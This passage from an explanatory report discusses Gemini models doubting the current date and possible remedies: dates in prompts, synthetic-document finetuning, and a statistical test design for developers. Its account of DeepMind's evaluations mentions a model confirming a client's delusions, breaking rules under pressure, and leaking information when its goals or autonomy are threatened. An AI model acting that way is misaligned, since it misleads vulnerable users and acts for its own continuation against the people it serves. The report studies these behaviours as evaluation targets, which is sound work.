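In most applications, the developer's program can put the date in the prompt, so the model doesn't need a tool call to get it. A clock function is more useful in a session that lasts for days, where the date at the top of the conversation becomes outdated. The model still needs search for recent events, but not to find out what year it is.

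### Changing the training

After comparing SFT-only models with the finished ones, Google DeepMind called SFT a "high leverage place to intervene" and planned to try interventions there. Its fifth research update, *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, describes such an attempt, but the attempt did not target date disbelief.

The researchers started with a short list of desirable traits. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a situation in which the trait would matter, wrote a user's request, and answered it while its system prompt described the trait. It then revised the answer in a separate conversation. The researchers removed the system prompt and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the requests and answers, so that Flash would learn to show the traits without instructions. In some versions, they first trained Flash on invented forum threads, blog posts, emails and research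 papers about a Gemini that already had these traits, a stage called midtraining.

Google DeepMind used four tests. One checked whether the model, acting as a therapist, would confirm a client's delusions. Another checked whether it would break rules under pressure to perform, and a third whether it would do something harmful, such as leaking information, when its goals or autonomy were under threat. In the last, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to make it act against a trait. Training on the example answers improved results on all four tests, with gains from mild to significant, and midtraining improved results on most of them. General ability hardly changed. The update has no score for date disbelief, so it shows only that this kind of training can change Gemini's behaviour.

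Anyone adapting the method to dates would face several problems the researchers ran into. Their early midtrained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably act on them in conversation. Similarly, a model might correctly explain that people use models long after the training cutoff and still call a document from 2026 a simulation.

If every example the model learns from shows it accepting a surprising date, it may learn to accept any date. The examples would also need to include some false dates that it should question.

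Some of Google DeepMind's models also became worse at using tools, because the new examples contained no tool calls. That would be especially unwelcome here, since search is one of the other remedies. Mixing in Gemini's ordinary SFT data helped prevent this, but the response-swapping experiment suggests that models can learn to doubt the date from this data even after the examples that mention dates are removed. Google would probably have to replace the responses to prompts about dates as well as add new examples.

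Training a model to hold its position could make disputes about the date worse. Google DeepMind wants Gemini to resist a client who keeps escalating a delusion, and cites changing its position whenever a user expresses a new opinion as an example of a fault. A model that takes the year to be 2024 may treat a user who insists it is 2025 like that client. To prevent this, the training examples would have to include users who contradict the model and are right.

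A simpler change would be to include a date in the system prompts used for SFT. When van Adrichem and colleagues did this with a small OLMo2 model, it became much better at stating the year given in its prompt. They did not test whether the model believed documents from that year, or try the change on a model of Gemini's size.

Two more ambitious ideas are still proposals. One is to update models every month, so that they encounter less unfamiliar news. The gap between the end of a model's training data and its use can already be short. Willison was writing about Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September 2026, and its training data ended that June. But people also keep using older models. Anthropic was still revising the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 more than nine months after that model's reliable knowledge ended. Newer data also wouldn't remove a model's habit of doubting, so it could still doubt later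 events.

The other proposal is to train models on a written account of what it is like to be a deployed model. The account could explain that training ended months ago, that users live in a later year, and that unfamiliar events are normal. Google DeepMind used similar documents for midtraining, but the team went many weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of ability.

### A test for developers

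A developer can find out fairly cheaply which of the simpler remedies works for a particular model. The test needs a set of genuine documents from the past few months and a plain task, such as summarising them. Each document goes to the model in four fresh conversations:

| System prompt | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| No date | Shows how much the model doubts by default | Shows what search achieves alone |
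| Today's date | Shows what the date achieves alone | Shows what the two achieve together |

The developer then scores every response twice, once for doubt about the date in the reasoning and once for doubt in the answer. A single score would hide cases like Kaufman's. Even the reasoning score may miss some doubt, since outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning. When search is on, recording whether the model searched helps distinguish a search tool it never used from one that made no difference.

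All other settings should stay the same. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, so lowering it to make the answers more repeatable could distort the result.

Suppose that 80 of 800 responses, or 10 per cent, express doubt. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 800) ≈ 0.021

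or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8 and 12 per cent. With only 80 responses the margin would be between 6 and 7 points, too wide to detect most improvements. The difference between two conditions has a wider margin than either rate, about 3 points for two separate sets of 800 responses with rates near 10 per cent. Using the same documents in both conditions usually narrows it.

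The formula assumes 800 different documents with one response each. Ten responses to each of 80 documents would contain less information, because a document that makes the model suspicious once will probably do so again. The formula also ignores scoring errors. If a language model does the scoring and wrongly flags 3 per cent of normal responses, a Gemini model that never doubts the date will score 3 per cent. Someone should check a sample by hand.

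The developer could also test a third system prompt that gives the date, the training cutoff and an explanation of the gap between them, to see whether the explanation helps more than the date alone. Adding invented documents with obviously impossible dates would show whether a remedy had made the model too gullible to question them.

### The later Gemini models

In experiments in June 2026, Google DeepMind also found date disbelief in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version than the one Karpathy used. The team's measurements do not cover Gemini 3.5 Flash, later Flash models, or Gemini 4. Google's description of Gemini 3.5 Flash as stable and ready for large-scale use does not establish how the model treats an unexpected year.

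Gemini models may still have needed help with the current year in 2026. Google kept the reminder of the year in its advice for Gemini 3 Flash, changing it from 2025 to 2026. Google does not explain why the model needs the reminder, so this is not an admission that Gemini doubts the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reported that Gemini Pro had treated 2026 as a future year but did not specify the version.

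Results for older models don't reliably predict how newer ones will behave, because new training responses could weaken or strengthen a model's doubt about the date. Running the same 800 prompts on the newer models would show which has happened.
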